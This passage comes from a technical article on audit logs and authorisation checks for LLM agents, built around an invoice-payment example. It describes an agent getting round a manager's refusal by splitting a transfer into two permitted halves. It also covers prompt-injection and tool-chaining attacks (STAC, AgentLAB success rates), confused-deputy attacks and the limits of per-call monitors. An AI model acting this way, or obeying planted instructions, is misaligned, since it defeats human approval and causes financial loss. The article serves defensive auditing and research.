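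Sharif illustrates the format with a payment agent that transfers 500 pounds, and the example shows how hard the rules are to follow:

- The agent first screens the recipient against a sanctions list. The record for that call claims to have been written before the action, yet it includes the call's duration, 145 milliseconds, which nobody could have known until the call ended.
- The record of the authorisation decision contains a policy identifier next to a language model's name and a confidence score of 0.97. An auditor couldn't tell whether a policy service or the model itself had approved the transfer.
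- The payment has no response record, so the log contains a status for it but no hash of the payment server's answer.

A company can fix some of these faults itself. Under the draft, programs that process the records should preserve unknown fields in `action_detail`, so the harness could add fields there for a pseudonymous identifier of the instructing user, the policy version and the credential's scope. It couldn't add the payee in readable form without breaking the ban on raw data.

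Log entries are small, so storage is not a good reason to leave fields out. Sharif estimates that a record with optional fields is 800 to 2,000 bytes, and that a year of records from an agent producing 10,000 a day would take 3.6 to 7.2 gigabytes. The payment entry at the start of this section would be under 2 kilobytes. Full tool results can be much larger, which is another reason to store them separately.

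### What the monitoring schema leaves out

The schema by Kekatos and colleagues records the payee better. It includes the recipient in readable form, the source of the value and the approval, which would expose the theft. But it was designed for monitors and lacks much of what an auditor would need to assign responsibility, including which policy allowed the payment, which credential the agent used and whether the tool reported an error.

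The researchers chose the fields partly by checking what existing datasets lacked. They examined AgentDojo runs, 483 recorded attacks from STAC and 571 records from R-Judge. Only six of the STAC attacks and two of the R-Judge records contained an explicit approval. A payee or other recipient was identifiable in 38.8% of AgentDojo runs, 58.4% of STAC attacks and 5.8% of R-Judge records. None of the three datasets had real timestamps or a structured record of what had changed. Researchers have therefore had little data for testing monitors that use approvals or elapsed time. These are research datasets, so the figures don't show how often companies leave the same fields out of their own logs.

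At least two of the fields are harder to record than Kekatos and colleagues suggest. They argue that the harness has every field when it calls a tool, but `state_after` doesn't exist until the tool has finished, and reading a balance before and after each payment may take two extra requests to the bank. `source` depends on the uncertain matching of values to earlier results. The remaining fields are easy to record, and a company could start with those.

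### The payment as an OpenTelemetry span

With default settings, an OpenTelemetry span for the payment might contain little more than the operation (`execute_tool`), the tool's name, a call identifier, and the start and end times. Of these attributes, OpenTelemetry always requires only the operation. Arguments and results are off by default because they may contain sensitive information, so an auditor would again be unable to read the payee, but here the company can change a setting to record them in full.

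The span for the tool call doesn't include the agent's identity or the conversation's identifier. Those belong to the surrounding span for the agent's run, and OpenTelemetry asks for them only when they are available. If the company loses the outer span, which can happen when it keeps only a sample of spans to save money, the inner one shows a payment by an unidentified agent. OpenTelemetry's software also normally exports a span only after the operation has ended, so a crash during a transfer may leave no record.

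Field names are also a difficulty because OpenTelemetry's conventions are still in development. Greptime (2026), a database company, lists changes in every release from version 1.37 to 1.41. In 1.37, for example, `gen_ai.provider.name` replaced `gen_ai.system`. The conventions also now have their own repository, according to OpenTelemetry's *Moved*. OpenTelemetry tells developers whose software uses version 1.36 or earlier to keep the old names by default until the user opts in to the new ones. Two programs in the same company may therefore use different names for the same thing, and a search for one name would miss records that use the other. A company should therefore note which version each program follows.

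OpenTelemetry is still worth using for the links between calls, since many tools already support it. The harness can attach the trace identifier to its audit entries and write those entries to a separate, unsampled log. Developers can then keep their ordinary traces, and an auditor who needs more detail about the 3,600-euro payment can follow the identifier to the trace.

### No agreed standard yet

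The Agent Audit Trail is still a draft, not an established standard. Individuals can submit drafts to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes many of the internet's technical standards, without its endorsement. The IETF's page for Sharif's March version lists it as an individual submission that no IETF group has taken up. The August revision, which replaced that version and expires on 19 February 2027, includes the IETF's standard warning that such drafts are work in progress.

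In a broader IETF proposal, *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)*, Kühlewind (2026) requested a meeting in May to form a working group on audit records for agents. Kühlewind argues that existing logs and authorisation systems each capture part of what happened, but that no common method connects the user's intent, the delegation, the permissions and the resulting actions across organisations. According to the request, the group would have to create a data model for the records from scratch. A separate IETF draft outlines an architecture for making those connections.

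A company that deploys an agent now will have to choose its own fields and may need to convert them later. Readable, separate fields are much easier to convert than a single line of text, but conversion can't add a policy version or an instructing user that the harness never recorded. The company should also keep the definition of every `entry_version` with the log, so that an auditor in 2030 can look up what `trust: company-record` meant in 2026.

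## Recording and recognising a call that was not authorised

The fields of a log entry can separate unauthorised calls into five cases, each of which needs a different response:

| Case | Fields that identify it | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Refused before execution | `decision` is `deny`, `status` is `cancelled`, and there is no start event | Keep the entry and look at what the agent did next |
| Executed despite a refusal | `decision` is `deny`, but the call has a start event or a transfer at the bank | Suspend the tool, try to recover the money, repair the enforcement code |
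| Executed with no check | `status` is `completed`, but `decision` and `policy_version` are null | Suspend the tool, add the check, run the rule over past calls |
| Executed under an expired or already used approval | `decision` is `allow` and there is an approval, but the call started after the approval expired or exceeded its permitted number of executions | Withdraw the approval, ask the bank about duplicates, repair the software that let the call through |
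| Permitted by policy but outside the user's task | `decision` is `allow`, `status` is `completed` and every permission is valid, but the call doesn't fit the user's request | Ask the user, and treat a "no" as a possible attack |

A program can find the first four by comparing fields. The last, which covers the 4,900 euros sent to the thief, is harder.

### A refused call that runs anyway

If the log records the decision and the outcome in separate fields, an auditor can find calls that were refused but ran anyway. Suppose a manager declines a transfer and a bug then sends the money. The entry contains both `decision: deny` and `status: completed`, and the auditor can search for that combination. If the log had only a `status` field, the harness would write "denied" when the manager declined. The log would then lack any record of the payment if the harness left that value alone, or of the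 refusal if it changed the value to "success".

Deng, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Authorization for LLM Agents*, found this fault in published software. They took public workflows for n8n, a tool for automating business processes, and tested ones that pause so a human can approve or reject a step. They ran each workflow twice from the same point, once with an approval and once with a rejection, and intercepted its outgoing requests. A rejection stopped the action in 55 of the 59 workflows where they could compare the two runs, but the action went ahead in the other four. Three of these did not check the reviewer's answer before sending a customer reply, queueing a video or publishing a social media post. The fourth followed its rejection branch, but that branch wrote "Status=Approved".

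All four workflows contained an approval step, so a check that only looked for such a step would have passed them. The researchers chose workflows whose approval paths they could interpret, so four in 59 isn't an estimate of how common the fault is. They also tested three language models on 100 actions each that the user had rejected, and no model carried out any of them. This suggests that a company should check its own code for the fault before it checks the model.

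The fourth workflow also shows why an auditor can't rely on a status written by the software under investigation. Deng and colleagues looked at what each action had changed. The invoice company can do the same with the bank's list. If a call has a `deny` decision but its identifier appears on that list as a payment reference, the refusal failed, whatever `status` contains.

### A call that nobody checked

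Many agents run tool calls without checking whether the arguments are allowed, because the software they are built on doesn't check this by default. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (Mellafe Zuvic, 2026) examined the public code of LangChain/LangGraph, LlamaIndex and the Stripe Agent Toolkit, which developers use to build agents. All three let a developer choose which tools an agent has, but none checks by default whether a particular call with particular values is allowed. In a test with a simulated shop, a model's output included a call to change the shop's payout account to an attacker's, and LangChain made the change. The account number was in the right format, and nothing compared it with the shop's verified accounts.

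A call that ran without an authorisation check should appear in the log as a completed call with no decision. If the harness writes `allow` unless the call is denied, an unchecked call looks the same as a permitted one. To prevent this, the harness should copy `decision` and `policy_version` from the policy service's response and leave them null if there was no response. A null can also mean that the log lost the decision event, so the investigator should look for a gap in the sequence numbers before concluding that the check never ran.

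It's better to prevent unchecked calls than to detect them afterwards. In *AgentCap* (2026), the policy engine issues a short-lived token for a call only after every check has passed, and a gateway verifies the token before forwarding the call. A call that skipped the checks would have no token, so the gateway would stop it.

A recorded decision doesn't prove that the check was sound. An early version of ScopeGate, a checker built by Mellafe Zuvic, accepted a payment whose amount was `NaN` ("not a number"). The code refused amounts greater than the limit, and `NaN` isn't greater than anything. A log of that call would have contained a normal `allow`, and only the recorded arguments would have revealed the mistake.

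### One approval, several payments

Suppose the manager approves one transfer of 8,000 euros to a furniture supplier. The harness obtains a single-use token and the bank makes the payment, but the connection fails before the confirmation arrives. The agent proposes the transfer again. The authorisation server recorded that the first token was used, but not that this used up the approval, so it issues a second token. The bank pays twice, even though each token was valid and worked only once.

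Xu, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Single-Use Tokens*, call this *semantic replay*. They ran agents from three model families on 282 high-risk actions and deliberately left them unsure whether each action had worked. Over 10,152 runs, the agents proposed an equivalent call again 39.8% of the time. The rate depended on the cause:

| What left the outcome uncertain | Runs with an equivalent second call |
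|---|---|
| Lost confirmation | 58% |
| Timeout | 46% |
| Ambiguous result | 31% |
| Delegation or restart | 24% |

These rates apply after a fault, so the rate in ordinary use should be far lower. But a company that makes thousands of payments will have some timeouts, and in the experiment a system that tracked only tokens issued a new token for every repeated request.

The log therefore has to count executions per approval. Xu and colleagues give each approval a budget *b*, which is 1 for the furniture payment, and require three counts to stay within it: the permissions issued, the executions started and the effects outside the system. Before calling the bank, the harness marks the approval as in use, in a single step that only one caller can complete. Two copies of the agent therefore can't both start the payment. A log without this control might contain:

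```
call-71  approval-19  key-5c2e  started    execution 1 of 1
call-71  approval-19  key-5c2e  timed out
call-74  approval-19  key-81d0  started    execution 2 of 1
```

The third column holds an *idempotency key*, which lets the bank recognise a repeated request. If call 74 had reused `key-5c2e`, a bank that supports such keys would have returned the first payment's result instead of paying again, and the harness could have counted both calls as one execution. If the bank ignores the keys, the company can limit how many payments it approves but can't guarantee that a retry won't pay twice.

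The count of how many times an agent has used an approval has to be stored outside the agent's conversation. When a harness restores an earlier point in a session after an error, the conversation may again end with an unused approval, although the bank has already paid. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* tested several log designs on 240 runs, half of them with deliberate faults. A log containing only tool calls revealed 16.7% of the faulty runs and missed the approvals that agents reused after such a restoration. The researchers designed both the faults and the logs, so the exact figure means little outside the test. But the weakness is general, since a second payment can look proper unless the log also includes the count.

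Approvals can also go out of date before anyone uses them. In one of Deng and colleagues' banking tests, the user approved a transfer provided that a reserve stayed in the account. Another payment then reduced the balance, and in all four approved runs with each model the software made the transfer anyway. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) collected 17 security advisories for faults that the makers of three agent products had fixed. In five, an approval stayed in force after the facts behind it changed, for example when a script was rewritten. In the other twelve, the approval had never covered the action the agent took.

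An unexpired approval with the correct identifier is not enough to show that a call was authorised. *From Approval to Execution* (2026) describes software that rebuilds an action from stored data after a human has reviewed it. If the data has changed, a different action runs under the same approval identifier. The approval record should therefore contain the payee, the amount, the expiry time, any conditions and the permitted number of executions, so that a program can compare all of them with the call just before it starts.

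### A permitted call outside the user's task

Every permission field logged for the 4,900 euros is in order, so to detect the theft, someone has to compare the agent's calls with what the clerk asked for. Shavit (2026) automated much of this comparison in *Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation*.

Before the agent reads anything, a language model receives the user's request, the agent's standing instructions and the full list of tools. It writes a plan, which Shavit calls an *intent graph*: a set of goals, the tools that may serve each goal, any conditions on their arguments, and the steps that must come first. The model may restrict an argument only to values that the request itself determines. For "pay the March invoice from the paper supplier", the plan might be:

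```
1  read_inbox        find the invoice
2  get_transactions  find earlier payments to the supplier
3  send_money        after step 1; payee must be paper-supplier
```

Planted instructions can't add a step, because the model writes the plan before anyone opens an email. Code then checks each call without using a model, in a median time of under 6 microseconds. It blocks a call if the plan doesn't include the tool or if a required earlier step is missing, and it flags a call whose arguments break a condition. It also flags calls that reuse values from a recently flagged call, and blocks those that would enable certain administrative actions.

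The thief's email made the agent call `add_payee`, which isn't in this plan, so the audit would block the call. But it would also block the call if the supplier really had changed banks. And if the clerk had asked the agent to pay a new supplier without giving an account number, the plan would have included `add_payee` with no condition on that number. The audit could then have allowed the theft. In Shavit's plans, 61% of goals had no conditions on arguments.

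Shavit tested the audit on recorded runs from AgentDojo, the collection of prompt-injection tests. An attack counted as successful if it had worked on the original agent and the audit would not have flagged its first malicious call. On 76 tasks kept aside for the test, the results were:

| Checks in use | Attack success | Harmless tasks with a flagged call |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45.7% | None |
| Tools in the plan | 10.2% | 16.2% |
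| Tools and arguments | 5.5% | 32.9% |
| Tools, arguments and order of steps | 3.3% | 40.4% |

The list of tools provided most of the protection. The later checks added a few points of security but flagged many more harmless tasks, so a company could reasonably start with the list alone. Shavit also let tools that only read the user's own data skip the audit. With all the checks in use, this exemption reduced the share of harmless tasks flagged to 31.6%, and the audit still caught as many attacks at the first step that could do damage.

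A second-stage reviewer, a reasoning model that examines only flagged calls, helped a little. It receives the user's request, the plan, the earlier calls and the flagged call, and decides whether the task needs that call. In a test with one set of plans, it reduced the share of harmless tasks flagged from 40.8% to 34.2%, while attack success stayed at 4.1%. It cleared 23 of 73 harmless calls and one of 238 malicious ones, an email search that the user's task might also have required. The reviewer never receives tool results, which protects it from most planted text but also meant it couldn't establish that the thief's account number came from an email.

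A company today would probably not see the same fall from 45.7% to 3.3%. The recorded agent used a model from May 2024, and the replay assumes that an agent doesn't try another route after the audit blocks a call. When Shavit ran a live pilot with a newer model, none of the 20 attacks succeeded even without the audit, so the pilot couldn't measure any benefit. False alarms are a more immediate problem. If a third of harmless tasks raise a flag, blocking every flagged call would make the agent tiresome to use. The invoice company could record flags on reading tools without acting on them, and ask the clerk only about flagged calls to `add_payee` or `send_money`.

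### The refused 7,200-euro transfer

If the manager declines a 7,200-euro transfer to the paper supplier, the authorisation and outcome fields of the full entry would look like this:

```json
{
  "authorisation": {
    "decision": "deny",
    "reason": "approval-declined",
    "policy": "payments",
    "policy_version": "12",
    "rule": "approval-above-5000-eur",
    "credential_id": "cred-88",
    "credential_scope": ["payees:add", "payments:send"],
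    "approval": {"required": true, "id": null,
                 "request_id": "request-31",
                 "answered_by": "manager-02"}
  },
  "outcome": {
    "status": "cancelled",
    "transfer_id": null,
    "result_ref": "results/call-83"
  }
}
```

`decision` contains the final decision, and the earlier "needs approval" stays in the log as a separate event. `approval.id` is null because no approval exists, while `request_id` points to the request the manager answered. The `reason` field distinguishes a manager's refusal from other outcomes, such as a request that expired unanswered. `result_ref` points to the message the harness sent back to the model.

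Refusals are worth keeping in the log partly because the refusal message becomes part of the next prompt and can influence everything the agent does afterwards. Jin and colleagues' harness instructs the model not to attempt the refused action by other means, though they didn't measure whether models follow this instruction. Explaining a refusal can also be useful. In Xu and colleagues' tests on 100 tasks under attack, agents safely completed 9 tasks without structured feedback on refusals, 37 with it, and 55 when they also used the reason for the refusal to make a new plan.

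The same explanation can help an agent get around a weak rule. The invoice company limits each transfer but not the total, so an agent told that 7,200 euros is "above the 5,000-euro limit" can infer that smaller transfers would go through. Mellafe Zuvic gave ScopeGate's reasons for refusal to an attacking model over 40 rounds, and none of the model's 29 unauthorised calls got through. Knowing the reasons didn't help the model because ScopeGate checked each call against fixed lists and limits.

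An agent that does something else after a refusal may be using a permitted fallback rather than evading the refusal. Santos-Grueiro withdrew coding agents' permission to publish to a live system, and in eleven of twelve runs they published to a test system instead. They had separate permission to do so, and their instructions named it as the fallback. To tell such a fallback from an evasion, an auditor has to read the refusal together with the calls that followed it.

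The log should make that connection explicit. *Causality Laundering* (2026) keeps refused calls in a graph of the agent's activity and links each one to later calls that it may have influenced. The invoice company's harness could more simply add an `after_refusal` field, containing the refused call's identifier, to every later call in the session. This requires no judgement about the agent's motives. Here the field would appear on the agent's next two transfers to the paper supplier, both of which were under the limit and permitted by the policy.

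## How permitted calls add up to escalated privilege

After the manager declined the 7,200-euro transfer, the invoice agent paid the paper supplier the same sum in two halves:

```
call-83  send_money  paper-supplier  7,200 EUR  deny
call-84  send_money  paper-supplier  3,600 EUR  allow  after_refusal: call-83
call-85  send_money  paper-supplier  3,600 EUR  allow  after_refusal: call-83
```

The policy service correctly allowed both 3,600-euro transfers because each was under the 5,000-euro limit, but the supplier now has the 7,200 euros that the manager refused to pay. Nobody stole a credential and no component malfunctioned. There may not have been an attacker, since the refusal alone could have led the agent to try smaller payments.

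Privilege escalation in ordinary software often starts with a bug. Ji and colleagues give the example of a Linux user who exploits a flaw to reach another user's files (horizontal escalation) or take full control of the machine (vertical escalation). The invoice agent did not exploit a flaw in any program, so a definition of escalation for agents has to cover harm done entirely with permitted calls.

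### Two definitions, tested on the split payment

Ji and colleagues define escalation as any action an agent takes outside the smallest set needed to fulfil the user's request. Messages to other agents count as actions, and so do the arguments of a call, so sending the right amount to the wrong account is an escalation.

This definition is strict. If the invoice already contains the supplier's account number, an agent that also looks up past payments has escalated, even though it has done no harm. The definition also works badly for the split payment. The clerk asked the agent to pay 7,200 euros, and once the single transfer was blocked, two smaller ones were arguably the fewest calls that could do it. *T_q* depends on what the user asked for and does not account for a manager's refusal, so on a literal reading the agent did not escalate.

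Chu defines *semantic privilege escalation* as a sequence of calls that are individually authorised but whose combined effect exceeds the intended scope of the authorisation. This definition fits the split payment better, because the manager's refusal arguably put the whole 7,200 euros out of scope.

The word "intended" makes this definition hard to apply. The company's written policy limits each transfer but not the total, so the two payments comply with it. The manager may have refused because the budget was exhausted, in which case the agent circumvented the decision. But the manager may have refused because the supplier had agreed to be paid in two instalments, in which case the agent did what everybody wanted. The log entry contains only `approval-declined`, which is consistent with both reasons. A company that wants to apply this definition should therefore ask approvers to record why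 they refused and whether the refusal covers the total or only that one transfer.

Here is how the two definitions classify four cases:

| What the agent did | Action outside the minimal set? | Semantic privilege escalation? |
|---|---|---|
| Looked up past payments that it didn't need | Yes | No, if it was meant to have that access |
| Paid a refused 7,200 euros in two halves | Unclear, because the clerk asked for the payment | Yes, if the refusal covered the total |
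| Added a thief's account and sent 4,900 euros to it | Yes | Yes |
| Sent 7,200 euros without the required approval | Not on a literal reading, if the clerk asked for it | No, because the call itself was unauthorised |

The last row shows a plain breach of a rule. Neither definition clearly covers such breaches, so a company still has to check for them separately. The minimal set is useful in experiments, where researchers write the task and can work out what it requires. The second definition is more practical for auditing because a company can write down at least part of the intended scope, for example as a limit on the total.

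### How the calls combine

An agent can get around any limit that applies to one call at a time by splitting an action across several calls. To move an amount *A* under a limit *L*, it needs ⌈*A*/*L*⌉ transfers. Moving 7,200 euros takes two transfers under a limit of 5,000 euros, and lowering the limit to 1,000 would only raise the number to eight. An agent limited to 100 customer records per query can likewise copy the whole customer list by running enough queries.

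In another pattern, the agent reads private data with one tool and sends it out with another. *MCP-38* (Shen, Toyoda and Leung, 2026), a catalogue of threats to systems that use the Model Context Protocol, describes an incident from early 2025 in which attackers placed malicious files in public GitHub repositories. When a developer's assistant read one of these files, the text led it to use a second tool to send out data from the developer's private repositories. Sandboxing the assistant didn't help, because it had legitimate access to the private data.

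The invoice agent can't send email, but if the company added a `send_email` tool, the agent could mail its `get_transactions` results to a stranger. Each call would be routine in other circumstances. Security software that watches the network for leaks may miss this because, as Shen and colleagues point out, it often doesn't inspect MCP messages. They also warn that an agent can infer private facts from sources that are harmless separately. A staff calendar and payments to a clinic, for instance, might together reveal that an employee is ill.

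One program can also read data and pass it to another program to send. Ji and colleagues describe this as collusion between phone apps, in which an app that can read a user's email credentials but has no internet access passes them to an app that does. A log that covers only one of the two apps would record only half of the escalation.

An agent can also make a permitted change that widens what its later calls can do. The invoice agent's `send_money` tool pays only accounts on the payee list, but the agent can add accounts to that list with `add_payee`. In the 4,900-euro theft, the thief's account passed the payment server's check against the list because the agent had added it a minute earlier.

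Chu describes a gradual version, *capability creep*, in which an agent accumulates more access over successive calls than any one task requires. An agent may also widen someone else's access, which Parisel (2026) calls *gatekeeping* in *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI*. For example, an agent might have no access to sensitive data but be able to approve another agent's request for it. A reviewer who checks only which data each agent can open would conclude that the approving agent was harmless.

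### The confused deputy

An agent that lacks a permission can sometimes get a more privileged agent to act for it. Norm Hardy named this problem in a 1988 paper, *The Confused Deputy*, which describes a compiler with permission to write to a system directory, where it recorded usage statistics. Users could choose a file for the compiler's debugging output. One user entered the name of the system's billing file, which was in the same directory, and the compiler overwrote the billing records. The user didn't have permission to change that file, but the compiler did, and it had no way to specify that it was writing the debugging output on the user's authority rather than its own.

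Language-model agents are especially prone to this because they take requests in ordinary language, often without checking whether the requester has the authority to make them. Ji and colleagues showed this in a system where every agent receives the others' messages. They installed a web search agent with hidden instructions alongside an agent that controlled a household's smart lock. When a user ran a search, the search agent, which had no access to the lock's tools, asked for the front door to be unlocked, and the lock agent unlocked it. Text planted in a search result could also make a search agent without hidden instructions send the same request.

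The same fault let John, the new employee, obtain customer records through the marketing team's agent, with John in place of the search agent. At the invoice company, a purchasing agent with no payment rights might ask the invoice agent to pay a supplier. The log entry would contain a valid credential, a permitted tool and an amount under the limit. Only the `parent` field would show that the request came from the purchasing agent, and an auditor would then have to check whether that agent was allowed to order payments.

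### Why checking one call at a time must fail

A check that receives only the proposed call has to give the same answer every time it receives that call. If the call is proper after one series of events and improper after another, the check will be wrong in one of the two cases. For example, a transfer of 3,600 euros to the paper supplier is proper if the supplier has sent an invoice for that amount, but improper if it is the second half of a payment that the manager refused. To distinguish the two, the check must also receive a record of the refusal and the first half of the payment.

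Kekatos and colleagues found a similar pair in AgentDojo's recorded banking runs. In both runs the agent called `read_inbox`, `get_transactions` and `send_money`, in that order:

| Step | Legitimate run | Attacked run |
|---|---|---|
| `read_inbox` | Returns a supplier's invoice | Returns an email with a planted instruction to pay "the March difference" |
| `get_transactions` | Returns past payments, including the supplier's account | Returns the same past payments |
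| `send_money` | Pays the supplier's account | Pays an account that appears only in the email |

The two transfers have different account numbers, but an account number doesn't show whether its owner is a supplier or a thief. If the payment history had contained the second number, paying it would have been as ordinary as paying the first. A check can identify the suspicious transfer only by comparing the final call with the earlier results, so it needs access to those results.

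Giving the check a list of verified supplier accounts is a good idea and would work for the banking pair. Such a list is itself a record of earlier events that the company keeps outside the session, and it protects the company only if the agent can't change it, whether with `add_payee` or by other means. The list wouldn't stop the split payment, because the paper supplier is genuine.

Kekatos and colleagues report that guardrails for agents mostly apply rules to the pending call, such as a maximum amount, a list of allowed tools or a confirmation before any deletion. Some guardrails can also remember earlier events, and a programmer could add checks that span several calls. But each company would have to write its own code for every such policy, and an auditor would find that code hard to review.

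A check based on an agent's call history needs the values that passed between the calls as well as the names and order of the tools. CaMeL, a defence against prompt injection, fixes the order of tool calls using only the user's request, before the agent reads anything an outsider could have written. Ji and colleagues tested it with a homeowner who asked an agent to give a daughter access to the front door, using the ID in a recent message. Someone had added text to the message that substituted a different ID. CaMeL read the message and granted access as planned, but to the wrong person.

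### Whether the model notices

The policy service may receive one call at a time, but the model usually has the whole conversation in its prompt, so it might detect where a series of requests is leading. *STAC* (Li, He and colleagues, 2025) tested this on a large scale. In one example, a user asks an agent to compress an important document to save space, then to delete the original because a compressed copy exists, and later to delete all compressed files. Each request seems routine, but together they delete every copy of the document.

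The researchers generated such cases automatically. One language model planned a chain of two to six tool calls, in which every call except the last had to be harmless. Another ran the chain in a simulated environment and repaired any calls that failed. A third wrote innocent-sounding user messages to go with the early calls. These messages, calls and results became the conversation history of the agent under test. Finally, a model playing the user had up to three messages to get the agent to make the last call.

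This produced 483 chains covering areas such as banking, travel and office work. The researchers tried them on agents built from eight models, including GPT-4.1, Llama 3.1 405B and Mistral Large. On average, the attack succeeded in 80.0% of cases after one message and 91.2% after three. Seven of the models exceeded 90%. The exception was Magistral Small, at 77.8%, which the researchers say is because it sometimes could not complete the task. Fewer than 4% of responses were explicit refusals.

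Several features of the test make 91.2% a poor estimate of the risk to a deployed agent:

- The agents under test never chose to make the early calls. The researchers wrote those calls into the history, so the test measured only whether an agent would take the last step after apparently cooperating so far.
- Much of the success didn't depend on the chain. On 390 of the cases, asking for the final step with no history succeeded 72.8% of the time, against 95.1% with it.
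- The attacker knew every tool and all the data in the environment. On 32 tasks with real MCP tools, where the attacker had to discover the data, the rate was 35.5%. It was 12.5% without a prepared chain.
- The same model, GPT-4.1, planned the attacks and judged whether they had succeeded.

The experiment is good evidence that a harmless-looking history makes a harmful step more likely, since the prepared chain increased the success rate by over 20 percentage points in both comparisons. Li and colleagues also instructed GPT-4.1 to weigh the harms and benefits of each call in light of the whole conversation. With this instruction, the attack success rate after one message fell from 87.4% to 58.6%, but after three messages it was back up to 86.7% because the attacking model had adapted to the refusals.

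Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AgentLAB*, later ran a similar attack on newer models. They compared it with open persuasion, in which the attacker tries over several messages to talk the agent into the whole harmful task:

| Model | Success by persuasion | Success by chaining tools |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 59.8% | 94.6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 46.2% | 95.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 27.2% | 73.3% |

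The GPT-5.1 result is striking because the researchers had checked that the tasks were harmful by keeping only those that GPT-5.1 consistently refused when they were stated openly. The comparison between the columns isn't quite fair, because the attacker had up to 20 messages for chaining tools and only seven for persuasion, which may account for part of the gap. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have all released newer models since, so these rates are best treated as historical. On these results, a company still has little reason to rely on the model to notice that a series of calls is adding up to something harmful.

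### Rules that remember earlier calls

Access rules that depend on what someone has already done are much older than language-model agents. In 1989, David Brewer and Michael Nash described one for consultants in *The Chinese Wall Security Policy*. A consultant who has not yet worked for any bank may open any bank's files, but after opening one bank's files may no longer open those of its competitors.

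The invoice company could similarly bar an agent from adding a payee after it has read an email from outside the company in the same session. This would have stopped the 4,900-euro theft, but it would also block almost every genuine new supplier, because new suppliers usually send their bank details by email. Requiring a human to approve the new payee would be more practical.

Fred Schneider worked out the limits of such rules in *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000). He considered a monitor that watches a program's steps and can stop the program before a forbidden step. Such a monitor can enforce a policy only if every violation becomes definite at some particular step, given what has happened so far, and nothing that happens later could undo it. A limit on total payments meets this condition. For the invoice agent, the monitor needs to remember only one number per payee:

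```
paid[payee] = total sent to this payee in the last 24 hours

when the agent proposes send_money(payee, amount):
    if paid[payee] + amount > 5000 and no human has approved it:
        hold the call and ask a human
    otherwise:
        allow the call and add amount to paid[payee]
```

If the paper supplier has received nothing else that day, the first transfer brings its total to 3,600 euros and goes through. The second would bring it to 7,200 euros, so the monitor holds it. The monitor would also hold the second payment if the supplier had sent two genuine invoices for 3,600 euros each, but an approver could then look at both invoices and release the payment.

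Leaks of private data are harder to define this way. Whether a secret influenced an email depends partly on what the agent would have written without it, and a monitor that watches only one run can't observe that. The monitor can enforce a cruder rule, such as "send nothing after reading private data", which prevents the leak but also stops many harmless emails.

Separation of duties, another old remedy, doesn't require keeping a history of each session. It means that nobody who can add a payee can also pay one. The company could take `add_payee` away from the invoice agent and give it to a human or a second agent, so the invoice agent could no longer add to its own list of recipients. But if a second agent had the tool, the invoice agent might ask it to add the account, which would recreate the confused deputy problem. Parisel argues that a review of an agent's permissions should therefore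 include those of every agent it can influence.

It is generally hard to determine in advance whether a series of permitted calls could give an agent a particular right, unless the designers restrict how permissions can change. Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman showed this in a classic analysis that Parisel cites. The invoice company can restrict permission changes, for example by preventing agents from editing policies, approvals or payee lists.

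Even then, an agent could stay within the payment total by waiting a day between the two halves, or by paying 3,600 euros into each of two accounts held by the same supplier. The company can enforce only the rules that someone has thought to write, so it also has to search its recorded sessions for harmful sequences that no rule forbids.

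## Detecting escalation in the recorded sequence

A company can check every recorded session against rules that refer to earlier calls, or it can use software that learns what ordinary sessions look like and flags the unusual ones. Rules that compare actual values, such as account numbers, have had better results so far. With either method, the number of false alarms largely determines whether the company can block payments automatically or only flag sessions for a person to review.

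### A rule about where the payee came from

In the 4,900-euro theft, the thief's account number appeared in an email but not in the company's payment history. A rule that would catch this is "no transfer to a payee unless an earlier lookup returned that payee". Temporal logic, which adds terms such as "always" and "once before" to ordinary logic, expresses it like this:

```
□ ∀p. ( transfer(p) → ◆ known_payee(p) )
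```

The square means "at every point in the log", ∀*p* means "for every payee *p*", and the diamond means "now or at some earlier point". A *monitor* is a program that reads the log one event at a time and raises an alarm when a session breaks a rule. For this rule, it only has to maintain a set of accounts:

1. When `get_transactions` returns past payments, the monitor adds their accounts to the set.
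2. When the agent proposes `send_money`, the monitor checks whether the recipient's account is in the set.
3. If the account isn't there, the monitor raises an alarm.

The response to `add_payee` must not count as a lookup, even if it repeats the account number. Otherwise the agent could make any account "known" by adding it to the payee list.

### A rule with a time limit

The two 3,600-euro transfers to the paper supplier would pass the payee rule, because the supplier's account is in the payment history. A daily limit of 5,000 euros per payee would catch them, and metric first-order temporal logic (MFOTL) can express it. "First-order" means that its rules can refer to values such as payees, and "metric" means that they can include time limits. The limit would look roughly like this, with times in hours:

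```
send(payee)
AND (total <- SUM amount; payee  ONCE[0,24] paid(payee, amount, call))
AND total > 5000
AND NOT ONCE[0,24] approved(payee)
```

This form describes a violation, which is what a monitor searches for. The second line adds up every payment to the same payee in the last 24 hours, including the current one. The last line makes an exception if somebody approved the larger sum in that time. Without the call identifier, the monitor would treat two payments of 3,600 euros to the same payee as one fact and count the money once.

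Simpler temporal logics can't express this rule directly, because a logic that handles only true and false statements can't add up numbers over a rolling window. *SoK* (2026) explains this limitation for a similar case.

Kekatos and colleagues tested rules with time limits in MonPoly, an existing monitor for MFOTL. One rule allowed an agent to export data only if the user had consented within the last 24 hours. In the test log, the user consented at hour 0, and the agent exported data at hours 12 and 48. MonPoly accepted the first export and flagged the second. The user consented again at hour 50, and MonPoly accepted an export at hour 60. The researchers wrote these logs themselves, so the test shows that the software handles time limits correctly but doesn't measure how often agents break such rules.

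### Five general rules on recorded attacks

For their main experiment, Kekatos and colleagues replayed existing recordings of agent runs through monitors. They wrote five general rules, each requiring an earlier approval for one kind of risky action: deleting or cancelling something, switching off a protection, moving money, sending data out, and changing a setting or device. A program classified each tool by words in its name. In one STAC chain, for example, the agent called `search_db`, `read`, `confirm_for_deletion` and `delete`. The `confirm_for_deletion` call counted as an approval, so the deletion raised no alarm.

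| Recorded runs | Number | Share with an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| STAC attack chains | 483 | 71.8% |
| Successful AgentDojo attacks on GPT-4o | 1,931 | 70.1% |
| Harmless AgentDojo runs with GPT-4o | 123 | 29.3% |
| Unsafe R-Judge records | 301 | 23.6% |
| Safe R-Judge records | 270 | 16.3% |

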